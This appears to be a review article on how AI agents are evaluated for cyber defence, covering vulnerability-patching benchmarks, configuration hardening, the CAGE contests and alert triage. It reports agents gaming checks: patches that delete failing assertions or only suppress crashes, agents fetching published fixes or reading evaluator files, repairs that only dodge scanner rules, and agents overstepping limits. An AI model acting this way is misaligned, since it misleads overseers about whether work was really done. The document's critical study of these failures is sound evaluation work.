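The top four agents are too close to rank with confidence, but they differ in consistency. Astra passed 138 tasks on all four attempts, more than any other agent, and another 44 on only some attempts. Opus 5.5 passed 132 on all four and another 66 on only some. A team that installs the first patch it gets might reasonably prefer Astra's consistency, although Opus 5.5 is still more likely to succeed on any one attempt. But a team that can check patches well would gain more from running Opus 5.5 repeatedly.

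More surprisingly, four attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 16 cents and produced at least one working repair on 73.6% of tasks, slightly more tasks than Astra repaired in four attempts costing over $15. DeepSeek passed only 92 tasks on all four attempts, so its patches need more checking. But at that price, a small project could afford to audit its code after every change.

Between them, the agents solved 230 of the 250 tasks. Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226, while Opus 5.5 alone solved 198, so running several models finds repairs that any one of them would miss.

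The leading agent also changes with the type of weakness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort the tasks into ten classes. Opus 5.5 and Astra each lead in three, Gemini 4 Argon in two and Muse Wonder in one, and the last is a tie. They conclude that a test covering only a few classes could rank agents differently from a broad one. That is plausible, but some of the changes in leader may be due to chance. The class on trust boundaries and request handling has 18 tasks, so a single task accounts for 5.6 percentage points of an agent's score. Differences in difficulty between classes seem more reliable because they hold for the average agent too. The best agent passed 58.3% of attempts on trust boundaries and 59.8% on authentication, but 79.5% on cryptography and secrets.

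The 250 tasks cover 185 weakness types, so most types have only one or two tasks, and a rare weakness counts about as much as a common one. A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would repair 67% of the flaws in a typical company's code.

CWE-bench counts refusals as failures. This is fair to someone choosing a tool, since a system that refuses an audit makes no repairs, but the published pass rates don't separate refusals from failed repairs. Outsiders could count the refusals on the 100 public tasks, because the logs of all 4,400 attempts at them are available.

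The other 150 tasks stay private, which keeps their answers out of training data. Agents' scores on the two sets differed by only 2.7 points on average, so there is no sign that memorised fixes inflated the public results. But outsiders can't inspect the private verifiers, so they have to rely on the authors, who work at a company called Collinear AI, for assurance that these are as sound as the public ones.

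Private tasks also can't show whether injected flaws resemble natural ones. An injected flaw may be easier to spot because it clashes with the code around it, or because the model remembers the original project and notices the changed lines. It may also be harder to spot if someone deliberately hid it. The AI Cyber Challenge could compare its injected flaws with the real ones its teams happened to find. CWE-bench doesn't allow that comparison because it scores only the repair of injected flaws.

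## Checking that a fix works

The simplest verifier for a patch reruns the proof of concept (PoC) and passes the patch if the program no longer crashes. But the crash can happen far from the programming mistake that caused it, so a patch can stop the crash without fixing the mistake.

### A crash fixed in the wrong place

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a patch for mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions called bytecode, and a virtual machine carries them out. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments, the values that a program gives to a function. When there are 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. When there are 15 or more, it packs them all into an array that takes up a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to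 determine whether to read them from an array.

The flaw, CVE-2022-1276, is a wrong number in the compiler. One kind of assignment passes two extra values along with the ordinary arguments, so the compiler should start packing the values into an array at 13 ordinary arguments. One of its checks uses 14. With exactly 13, the compiler leaves all 15 values unpacked, but the virtual machine handles 15 values as a packed array. It then uses an ordinary value as the array's address, reads memory it shouldn't, and crashes.

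The developers corrected the check in the compiler. An AI agent given the same flaw instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to confirm that the value is an array. The PoC stopped crashing the program, so the patch passed. But the agent had guarded only one of several routines that read arguments, and a similar assignment that goes through another routine still reads out of bounds. The new check can also make things worse when the first argument is an array, because the check then succeeds and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program continues with the wrong values, without a crash to reveal the error.

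The crash report makes this mistake more likely because it lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, and in mruby those were all in the virtual machine. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 300 flaws of SEC-bench, which grades a patch by rerunning one PoC. The agent passed 97.3% of the tasks. In 92 of them, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions in the crash report, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks changed a function in the report and still passed.

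### Testing more inputs and normal behaviour

PatchBench, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues built in response, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. It includes only flaws whose repair lies outside the functions in the crash report. The researchers wrote a reference patch for each task, because published fixes can be wrong. For example, an existing dataset listed one change to the graphics library Skia as a security fix, although the change only altered the format of the test inputs, which stopped the old PoC from working.

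More test inputs come from fuzzing the vulnerable program twice, for ten minutes each time. The first run starts from the proof-of-concept input and explores similar paths through the code, while the second is ordinary fuzzing. The first run found a median of 33 further crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four for the second. An agent's patch has to stop every crash that the reference patch stops.

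The patch also has to pass three checks of normal behaviour, which the paper calls semantic validation. Harmless inputs must not trigger any new memory error. On those inputs, the patched program must produce the same output, such as a decoded value or a generated file, as the program with the reference patch. It must also pass every unit test (a small test of one part of the code) that the reference version passes.

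The table shows how six of the 11 agents did as the researchers added checks. Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, could spend up to $20 per task, and the others up to $5.

| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
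| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Grading by the original PoC alone inflates the average success rate by a factor of 1.83, from 45.3% to 83.1%. The flaws tested were chosen because their crash reports are misleading. The inflation is probably smaller on an ordinary mix of flaws, many of which need a repair where the program crashes.

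The changes in ranking matter more to someone choosing a tool. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the same harness, but repaired slightly fewer flaws. Larger budgets didn't help much. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Agents rarely introduced new memory errors, and on average 95.7% of results passed the check for them. They more often changed what the program does, with only 75.5% of results matching the reference output and 79.9% passing the unit tests. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces in the loaded model. Buttercup, the system from Trail of Bits, stopped an overflow in the network analyser nDPI by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections. The most common mistake was adding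 a condition near the crash that was too narrow to catch related inputs. This accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check.

PatchBench's verifier still passes some bad patches. When the researchers reviewed accepted patches by hand, about 7% of those from Atlantis and from Codex left part of the root cause unfixed. They also found that all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison were wrong, so the verifier had correctly rejected them.

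A developer repairing a new flaw can't use this verifier in full, because it needs a correct patch for comparison. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one instead. That would catch accidental changes to ordinary output, but it would also flag a correct patch in cases like mruby, where the repair should change the output.

### Patches that match the published fix

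An agent can also pass by reproducing a fix that somebody else has already published. To estimate how often this happens, Shen and colleagues devised DiffBLEU, a score for how closely an agent's patch resembles the developers' patch:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D

T measures how many short sequences of code symbols the patches share, and K does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. S compares the structure of the code around the changes, and D compares how data moves through it. The score ignores comments and distinguishes added lines from deleted ones. The researchers count any patch that scores above 0.75 as memorised. They tested this threshold on 100 patches that three security researchers had labelled by hand as similar or not similar to the developers' patch. It flagged no dissimilar patches, and only 1.1% of the patches it left unflagged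 were similar.

On SEC-bench, 22.0% of Codex's patches, 27.7% of Claude Code's and 24.3% of those from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above the threshold, an average of about 25%. When the same three models got only the vulnerable code and no tools, the average was 11%. Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing the whole project helps a model recall the published fix.

The labelled patches show that DiffBLEU detects similarity, but patches can be similar for reasons other than memory. Many flaws need a simple bounds check that any competent programmer would write in much the same way, and an agent that can read the whole project can also copy its conventions.

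Le, Shi and Xing (2026) report in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that SEC-bench leaves each project's full history in place, including the later change that fixed the flaw. If the agents in Shen and colleagues' runs could read that history, they may have copied some of the "memorised" patches from it.

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University saw agents copy answers in their own tests. One Claude Code agent with web access fetched the published fix with its fourth action. Another searched the project's history for an earlier fix to a related flaw and followed it almost line for line. A third could read the evaluator's files because of a permissions mistake, and its patch was identical to the official one. The researchers point out that a sensible developer would also search a project's history when a flaw has come back, although doing so spoils the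 measurement. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed blocks internet access at the network level.

PatchBench makes copying harder by moving each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewriting the code around it, so that the published patch no longer fits. The share of patches above the threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. The choice of flaws may explain part of that drop, since about 40% of the patches changed a different place from the reference patch and therefore scored zero.

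### The maintainers' own tests

When maintainers fix a flaw, they often add a test that records how the program should now behave. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, collected 209 past flaws with such tests from 20 C and C++ projects. Their benchmark, PVBench, grades each patch first with the PoC and the project's older tests, and then with the test that came with the official fix.

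One of the flaws is in range(), a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. A faulty check of the endpoints' types could make PHP treat a number as text and crash. The maintainers corrected the check so that mixed endpoints go to the code that handles numbers. An automated repair system instead made range() report an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept one endpoint of each type, and range(9.9, '0') should return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The maintainers' new test checks for that list, and only their patch produces it.

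Yu and colleagues ran three repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and made five attempts per flaw with each combination. The systems produced 2,952 patches that passed the basic tests (the PoC and the older tests), but 1,250 of these (42.3%) failed the maintainers' new tests. For 28% of the flaws, some patches passed the basic tests but none passed the new test. More attempts would probably not have helped much with those flaws, and a team relying on the basic tests would not have known that the patches failed.

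Some bad patches passed even the maintainers' tests. The researchers compared the official fixes with the 1,702 patches that passed every test, and judged 74% of these patches equivalent to the official fix and 16% correct but slower or clumsier. The remaining 172 (10%) evaded a safety check instead of repairing the flaw, for instance by deleting the assertion that had failed or by allocating far more memory than the program needed. If the 1,250 patches that failed the new tests were all wrong too, about 48% of the patches that passed the basic tests were wrong.

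The models in PVBench date from 2025. Le and colleagues used the same method to test newer models on 112 flaws in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. Two of the three authors also worked on PVBench, so the study is not an independent replication. Each model ran once in the same harness.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
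| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 fixes that stopped a crash would still fail the maintainers' tests. That is a serious gap, but the newest model was better than earlier ones at repairing bugs as well as at suppressing symptoms. Success on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 points, while success at stopping crashes rose by 12.5. These figures, from Le and colleagues, contradict their statement that success on the maintainers' tests rose much more slowly.

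Giving an agent more information can raise its crash score much more than the quality of its patches. In Go projects, the proof of concept (PoC) is a short program that shows which function fails and how. When Le and colleagues gave it to Sonnet 4.0, the model stopped 16 more crashes out of 62, but only four more of its patches passed the maintainers' tests. In the C and C++ projects, instructions for building and testing the software raised the number of crashes stopped from 18 to 23 out of 25, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from seven to nine. An agent that can run a check will keep editing until it passes, so its score depends heavily on how much of the verifier it can see.

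### Correct patches that fail

Strict tests can fail good patches. One test written by the maintainers of Exiv2, a program that reads data about photographs, passes only if the program gives a particular error message when it opens a malformed file. A patch that safely rejected the file but gave a differently worded message would fail.

It is hard to tell how often the tests in PVBench wrongly rejected a correct patch. Yu and colleagues sorted all 1,250 failures into types of mistake, with no category for such patches. They also classed a patch as missing the root cause whenever it changed a different function from the official fix. That is a reasonable shortcut, but a flaw can sometimes have more than one good repair. The true share of wrong patches may therefore be somewhat lower than reported.

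AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) released to test repairs of crashes found by fuzzing, is stricter in another way because it compares the program's internal state after individual functions as well as its behaviour. Shen and colleagues object that two correct programs can reach the same result through different intermediate steps, which is why PatchBench compares only the final output.

Sometimes the evaluator's software marks a correct fix as a failure. In the web framework Fiber, an agent repaired a flaw correctly and, as instructed, updated the project's tests. The maintainers had edited the same test file, so the software couldn't insert their version and recorded the patch as a failure. Le and colleagues found such conflicts in up to about 32% of cases in a full run. They now restore the original test files before grading.

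They also found that Claude Code sends every command to a second, smaller model for a safety check before running it. Their setup had no connection to that model, so each command hung for about two minutes. Agents working on large projects, which need many commands, ran out of time and appeared less capable than they were.

### What people find when they read the patches

*PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge reviewed the submitted patches by hand after the contest because automatic checks make both kinds of error. Shen and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' review of the contest, which found that between 16% and 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta and from Claude Code were wrong even though they could pass every automatic check.

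Newer agents correctly repaired more of the same 63 planted flaws, but they still produced wrong patches that passed the automatic checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of model and harness, each of which produced one final patch per flaw. The team read all 630 patches. The best combinations repaired about 45 flaws correctly, and about 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The weakest repaired about 36, and about 40% of their passing patches were wrong. The 2025 version of Claude Code had repaired 33, and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong.

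Team Atlanta counted 145 wrong patches that had passed the checks. The largest group, 55 patches, changed what the program normally does. Another 38 treated only the symptom, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Some mistakes came from misjudging what an attacker controls. In a flaw planted in Wireshark, the program trusted a length that the sender of a packet can set to anything, and many agents still relied on that length in their patches. Replaying a crash would not reliably expose this mistake, because the attacker can choose another length.

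Human reviewers don't always agree either. Team Atlanta's reviewers were split on four patches. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of patches that pass functional tests but remain insecure, two researchers independently classified 35 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 on whether each patch was right, partly right or wrong. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A value of 0.63 is decent, but a difference of a few points between two agents could still depend on who read the patches.

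### Models as judges

Hand review is also slow, so several teams have used a model to check the patches instead. Judging patches is itself a useful defensive skill.

There is little evidence on how well models can check that a fix works. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model agreed with human experts in 48 of 50 cases, but it only had to decide whether a reported flaw matched a known one, which is much easier than deciding whether a patch is complete.

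*SecProbe* (2026), a test of coding agents with 353 tasks, had GPT-5.6 Luna rate every patch twice without seeing its earlier rating. The two ratings were within 20 points for 88.4% of patches, so the model is fairly consistent, but it could make the same mistake twice. Experts judged 29 of the 41 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points to be incomplete. They also judged eight of the 100 patches that had passed the executed tests to be incomplete. The true number may be higher if they read only the patches whose ratings differed by that much.

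Agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the patches were good. Suppose 100 patches stop a crash and 68 of them are right, which is close to the share for Opus 4.7 under the maintainers' tests. Suppose also that a judge accepts 95% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones. These two rates are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic:

Right patches accepted: 68 × 0.95 = 64.6

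Wrong patches accepted: 32 × 0.30 = 9.6

Share of accepted patches that are right: 64.6 ÷ (64.6 + 9.6) = 87%

Using the judge to filter the 100 patches raises the share that are correct from 68% to 87% and discards 3.4 correct ones. Its verdict is right on 87 of the 100 patches, but a judge that accepted every patch would be right on 68. A judge with an agreement rate of 80% could therefore be helpful or worthless, depending on the mix of patches.

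The rate at which the judge accepts wrong patches matters most. Cutting it from 30% to 10% would make 95% of the accepted patches right, while accepting every right patch would barely change the result. The result also depends on how many of the agent's patches are right. If only 40 of the 100 were right, the same judge would accept 38 right patches and 18 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted patches would be wrong.

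Repeated attempts make false acceptances more likely. The systems in PVBench produced only wrong patches for more than a quarter of the flaws. If an agent keeps submitting wrong patches for such a flaw until the judge accepts one, and the judge has an independent 30% chance of accepting each, the chance that one gets through within four attempts is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). In practice the judge's errors are probably correlated, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes and a judge tends to react to them in the same way. The chance would then be lower, but still at least 30%.

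Models seem to be more useful for choosing between patches. Team Atlanta gave GPT-5.3 Codex several patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices beat or matched the best single agent. Giving it more than three candidates didn't reliably help. The team thinks a clean repair stands out next to one that only suppresses the crash. But the model always had to pick a patch, so this method gives no protection when every candidate is wrong.

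CWE-bench uses model judges to check its verifiers rather than to score agents directly. While building the benchmark, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a panel of judges assess patches that the verifiers had also graded, then reviewed the disagreements by hand. The verifier's result stood unless the review showed it was wrong. If a judge had rejected a patch over something that affected neither security nor functionality, the patch still passed. This is a sensible use of an unreliable judge, because a false alarm takes some reviewing time, while a correct objection improves the verifier used to grade every agent. The process can't uncover a bad patch that both the verifier and the panel accept.

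## Hardening configurations and defending a running network

An evaluator can at least test a patch by replaying a proof-of-concept exploit, but hardening often has no exploit to replay. An administrator closes a port or removes a permission to block a future attack, and if no attack comes, nobody learns whether the change mattered. A change can also stop attacks by making the system unusable, as switching off a server would. A test of hardening therefore has to measure both how much harder an attack has become and how much of the system's normal work continues.

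### Checklists, counts and attacks

The simplest measure is compliance with a checklist. The Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, publishes the CIS Benchmarks, which are lists of recommended settings for widely used products. A scanner can check many of these settings automatically, and the score is the share of rules that the system passes. This is easy to run and repeat, but it gives trivial and vital rules equal weight. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) ran three scanners on 10,000 public configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It found 14,375 distinct misconfigurations, but only 1.5% were high severity, so an agent could fix 98% of them and still miss every serious one.

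Raw counts of warnings are also hard to interpret. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a high count for files written by a model could mean that the model is careless, its files define more infrastructure, or the scanner flags almost everything. Running the same scanner on files written by people helps distinguish these explanations.

An evaluator can instead count what an attacker could use, such as ports reachable from the internet or accounts with administrator rights. But closing 18 of a server's 20 open ports does little for security if one of the remaining two leads to a database with a default password. The count also doesn't show which ports the owner needs. *JAF* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing cloud misconfigurations, notes that telling required settings from avoidable ones takes knowledge of both the software and its environment.

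The most direct measure is to run the same attack before and after hardening while ordinary users keep working. For example, a scripted attacker might succeed in 80 of 100 runs before hardening and 20 of 100 afterwards, while 99% of legitimate requests still go through. The system's owner cares about both results, but they hold only for that attacker. The test also takes a lot of work to set up, because it needs a working system, a working attack and realistic users.

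### A container with one bad setting

Suppose a container runs a web service that shrinks photographs and saves a temporary copy of each upload in `/tmp`. Its configuration sets `readOnlyRootFilesystem: false`, so programs in the container can change any file that ordinary file permissions allow them to change. Ghorab and colleagues list this setting as a misconfiguration because an intruder could tamper with the container's own programs.

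The obvious fix, changing `false` to `true`, clears the scanner's warning and the service still starts, but every upload fails because the service can't write to /tmp. A better fix also attaches a small writable volume there.

| Configuration | Passes the checklist rule | Uploads work |
|---|---|---|
| Writable file system | No | Yes |
| Read-only file system | Yes | No |
| Read-only file system with a writable /tmp | Yes | Yes |

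The better fix stops a script that replaces the service's program file, but it may not stop one that saves its own program in /tmp and runs it from there.

### Tests of configuration repair

Few tests cover hardening configurations or defending a running network. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists five papers on hardening. Despite its name, *DefenderBench* (2025) has no hardening task, and in its network task the model plays the attacker.

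Most existing tests rely on scanners. Ghorab and colleagues asked six models to repair 13,495 misconfigurations in Kubernetes files. A repair counted if the file followed the official format and three scanners no longer raised any warnings. Given only the file, GPT-5.4 corrected 44.4% of the misconfigurations. It corrected 89.9% when the prompt also named the type of misconfiguration, and 90.6% when the prompt included a description as well. Adding a rule-based program that repairs formatting errors raised this to 98.6%.

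Much of the early failure had little to do with security, since 30.5% of GPT-5.4's results in the file-only setting could not be read as configuration files. The far smaller Mistral-7B scored 97.0% with all the help, so the full setup barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Nobody ran the repaired configurations, so the photograph service with broken uploads would have passed the checks. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee that a repaired system behaves as before.

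They also report that the models introduced fewer new misconfigurations when given descriptions. However, for five of the six models, the counts with a description are identical to those with the file alone, which looks like a copying error. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a test with 70 misconfigurations, tracks new misconfigurations more carefully by recording every rule a file breaks before the repair, so that newly broken rules can be identified.

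A scanner can also stop reporting a weakness that is still there. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three older models on files for Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from text descriptions. Each model had to fix one named warning in each of 96 cases, 68 from real projects and 28 with an injected defect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cleared the warning in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of its repairs produced a valid plan, which is Terraform's preview of what it will build, and 10.4% of the repaired files passed every scanner rule.

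The two lower figures understate the model's skill. Many of the real projects couldn't produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment lacked software they depended on. The prompt also told the models to leave unrelated parts of the file alone, so other warnings would remain.

Reading the repairs gives better evidence. The researchers examined the 14 real-world repairs by Gemini for which they could compare plans before and after, and judged that ten had removed the warning but left the weakness. In one type of case, the model rearranged an access policy so that the scanner's rule no longer matched, although the policy still granted access to every resource. The other models had similar rates, all 57% or more. Fourteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that a cleared warning is weak evidence that a repair worked.

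*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could bring running Linux machines into line with a STIG, the US defence department's equivalent of a CIS Benchmark. Three virtual machines started with about 25, 80 and 250 failed rules, and the agents had up to three attempts at each rule, with a new scan after each attempt. In the best result, the agents fixed 73% of the failed rules. One agent reviewed each proposed change for possible disruption, but the score was based on the scans, not on a test of whether services still worked. The system skipped rules about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could stop the machine from starting.

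The better models fixed a larger share of the findings on machines that had more findings. Hamara and colleagues suggest that those machines had more problems that were easy to fix, such as wrong file permissions. If so, an evaluator could raise the score just by adding easy misconfigurations.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) comes closer to testing whether normal use continues. In its 20 tasks, agents diagnose or repair live applications, and a program checks each repair while traffic keeps running or after the affected service restarts. Its incidents are operational failures rather than attacks, but a hardening test could use the same method. Such a test should also record changes the agent wasn't asked to make. *Incident-Arena* cites a study in which coding agents given vague instructions for operations work overstepped their limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

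### CyberStrike's access-control tasks

CyberStrike, a benchmark from the AI company Turing, has 200 tasks, of which 120 are defensive and 48 of those involve hardening access control. According to Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026), the agent usually has to change a program's source code, so these hardening tasks overlap with repairing flaws. The verifier attacks the result and checks that legitimate use still works, and the agent gets credit only if the result passes every check.

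GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33% of attempts at the defensive tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 31%. The other four models scored between 2% and 16%. Turing's announcement gives no separate result for the 48 hardening tasks, so these figures can't show how well any model hardens access control. In defensive work, agents most often failed by closing the main weakness but leaving a related path or setting open. Some agents made the opposite mistake and blocked legitimate users.

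All-or-nothing grading makes some near misses look like complete failures. On one task, GPT-5.5 Cyber earned at least 95% of the partial credit in all three attempts but failed each time because a login cookie lacked two protective flags. The flags stop scripts from reading the cookie and limit when other websites can make the browser send it. An attacker would usually need a second weakness to exploit the missing flags, so this part of the test is closer to a checklist of recommended settings than to a simulated attack.

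CyberStrike is a benchmark from Turing, a vendor that builds training data for AI models and so has a commercial interest in showing that current models fall short. But Turing has published the dataset, so outsiders can check the tasks.

### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE challenges are public contests that test defence during an attack. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership, runs them on a simulator called CybORG. The first two used a small office network and the third a network of drones. In CAGE 4, five agents defend a larger organisation's network against a scripted attacker while simulated employees try to work. Most entrants train their defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score.

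A CAGE 4 game lasts 500 steps. A defending agent can inspect a machine, set up a decoy, remove a malicious process, block traffic between zones or restore a machine to a clean state. The team loses points when employees can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Scores are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. A team that blocked all traffic would lose many points because employees couldn't reach the services they need.

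The total depends on how many points are assigned to each of these losses. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, object that the scoring assumes an attacker who wants to disrupt services. A defender could lose very few points to an intruder who quietly took control of machines to steal data.

There is also a penalty that the published reward tables omit. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that the simulator deducts a point for every command to restore a machine, even when it discards the command because the agent is still busy. They tested this on H-MARL Expert, one of two leading defenders with public code, by switching off the check that stops it from sending commands while busy. Its score fell by 146 points, more than doubling its loss, although it carried out exactly the same actions. The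 penalty also accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between H-MARL Expert and KEEP, the other defender.

Small differences on the leaderboard may be due to chance. The top two entries are 4.65 points apart, but Rice and colleagues found that identical copies of KEEP could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 starting conditions. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that the simulator for an earlier contest, CAGE 2, had bugs, including mislabelled decoys, that probably influenced the strategies defenders learned.

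Castro and colleagues tested language models in CAGE 4 and compared them with their own trained version of KEEP. Against several scripted attackers, a team of five agents running GPT-4o-mini scored an average of −2,547, compared with −493 for the KEEP team. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting critical services, the language-model team did worse than no defence. It was also about 100 times slower than the KEEP team.

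This is weak evidence about what language models can do now. Each test used only two games, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the models how the game was scored, and they suspect that their warnings about disruption discouraged the models from restoring machines. They also left the option of doing nothing out of the prompt, so the agents probably kept sending commands while busy, and the simulator would have discarded those commands.

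### The attacker behind the score

Defenders can prepare for the particular attackers in a contest. The first CAGE challenge scored each entry against three known attackers. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winning team trained one defender against each of two attackers and a third program to choose between them. Winning this way gives little reason to expect success against an attacker that resembles neither. *Ask the Expert* (2026), in which a language model advises a learning defender, still evaluates its system against the same two scripted attackers.

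Training a defender only against the attacker it is expected to face doesn't always work best. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained one defender against one of two CAGE 2 attackers and another defender against both. Against the attacker they had both trained on, the first defender scored slightly lower than the second.

A modest change to the attacker can greatly change a defence score. Rice and colleagues kept the CAGE 4 attacker's list of actions but made the attacker take over machines faster, return to machines it already controlled and spend more time causing damage. Scores fell from −187 to −1,116 for the defender KEEP and from −136 to −843 for the defender H-MARL Expert.

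*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant et al., 2026) trained a separate attacker against each of four CAGE 4 defenders. A small language model planned an attack, another model turned the plan into code, and the planner learned from how well the attack worked. *Trident* also trained a simpler attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Defender | Default script | Simpler trained attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
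| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| MARL, agents trained separately | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL with a learned coordinator | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |

Trident increased the defenders' losses by 628% on average but left their ranking unchanged. However, the choice of attacker can determine whether two defenders score far apart or almost the same. H-MARL with a learned coordinator lost 739 points more than KEEP against the default script, but only about three points more against the simpler attacker.

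To make a defence score useful, evaluators should therefore report which attacker they used and test the defender against several, including at least one trained to beat it. Live contests between AI attackers and defenders, such as those in Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), also let each side react to the other. It is still unknown whether a good CAGE score predicts good protection of a real network. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to attacks on a production network.

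## Triaging alerts, hunting intruders and cleaning up after them

The defenders in the CAGE contests choose from a short list of actions on a simulated network. In a real security operations centre, much of the work is reading logs, and how hard that is depends on what the reader already knows. An analyst doing alert triage starts from one warning. A threat hunter has no warning and searches the logs for an intruder the detection rules may have missed. A responder knows that an intruder got into a particular machine and must find and undo everything the intruder did there. The best published scores for AI systems on such tasks range from 98% down to 3.8%, and much of that spread seems to come from how much the evaluator gives the agent to start with.

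### Recall, precision and the base rate

A pass rate suits patching, where a failed task means one flaw left unrepaired. In triage, an agent can make two kinds of mistake with very different consequences. If it closes a real alert, the attack may continue unseen, and if it escalates a harmless one, an analyst loses some time. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, and when attacks are rare, an agent can score well without catching any. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a program that closes every alert is right 99.9% of the time.

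Recall alone is no better, because a program that escalates everything has a recall of 100%. Evaluators therefore report recall together with precision, and often combine them into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. But precision depends on the base rate of attacks, so an F1 score from a test full of attacks doesn't carry over to a network where attacks are rare.

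### Deciding on one alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests triage with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through a monitoring system and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. The attack caused 225 of these, and the other 1,022 were harmless. The agent gets one alert, searches the logs for anything related, then closes or escalates the alert.

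The researchers compared five standard agent designs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches, then decides. ReAct makes up to five, using each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine criticises and revises its first decision. Chain-of-Verification writes and answers questions about its decision.

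Direct-Prompt missed 40.4% of attack alerts, the lowest share among the designs tested. Chain-of-Verification missed the highest share, 70.2%, although it used over six times as many tokens. Both self-checking designs became less accurate after reviewing their own decisions. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

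Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations whose searches returned no records. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result shows only that one query matched nothing, perhaps because the agent chose the wrong time window, but the agents often treated it as evidence that the alert was harmless. Better searches might not have prevented all of these misses, since some of the alerts may have been hard to judge anyway.

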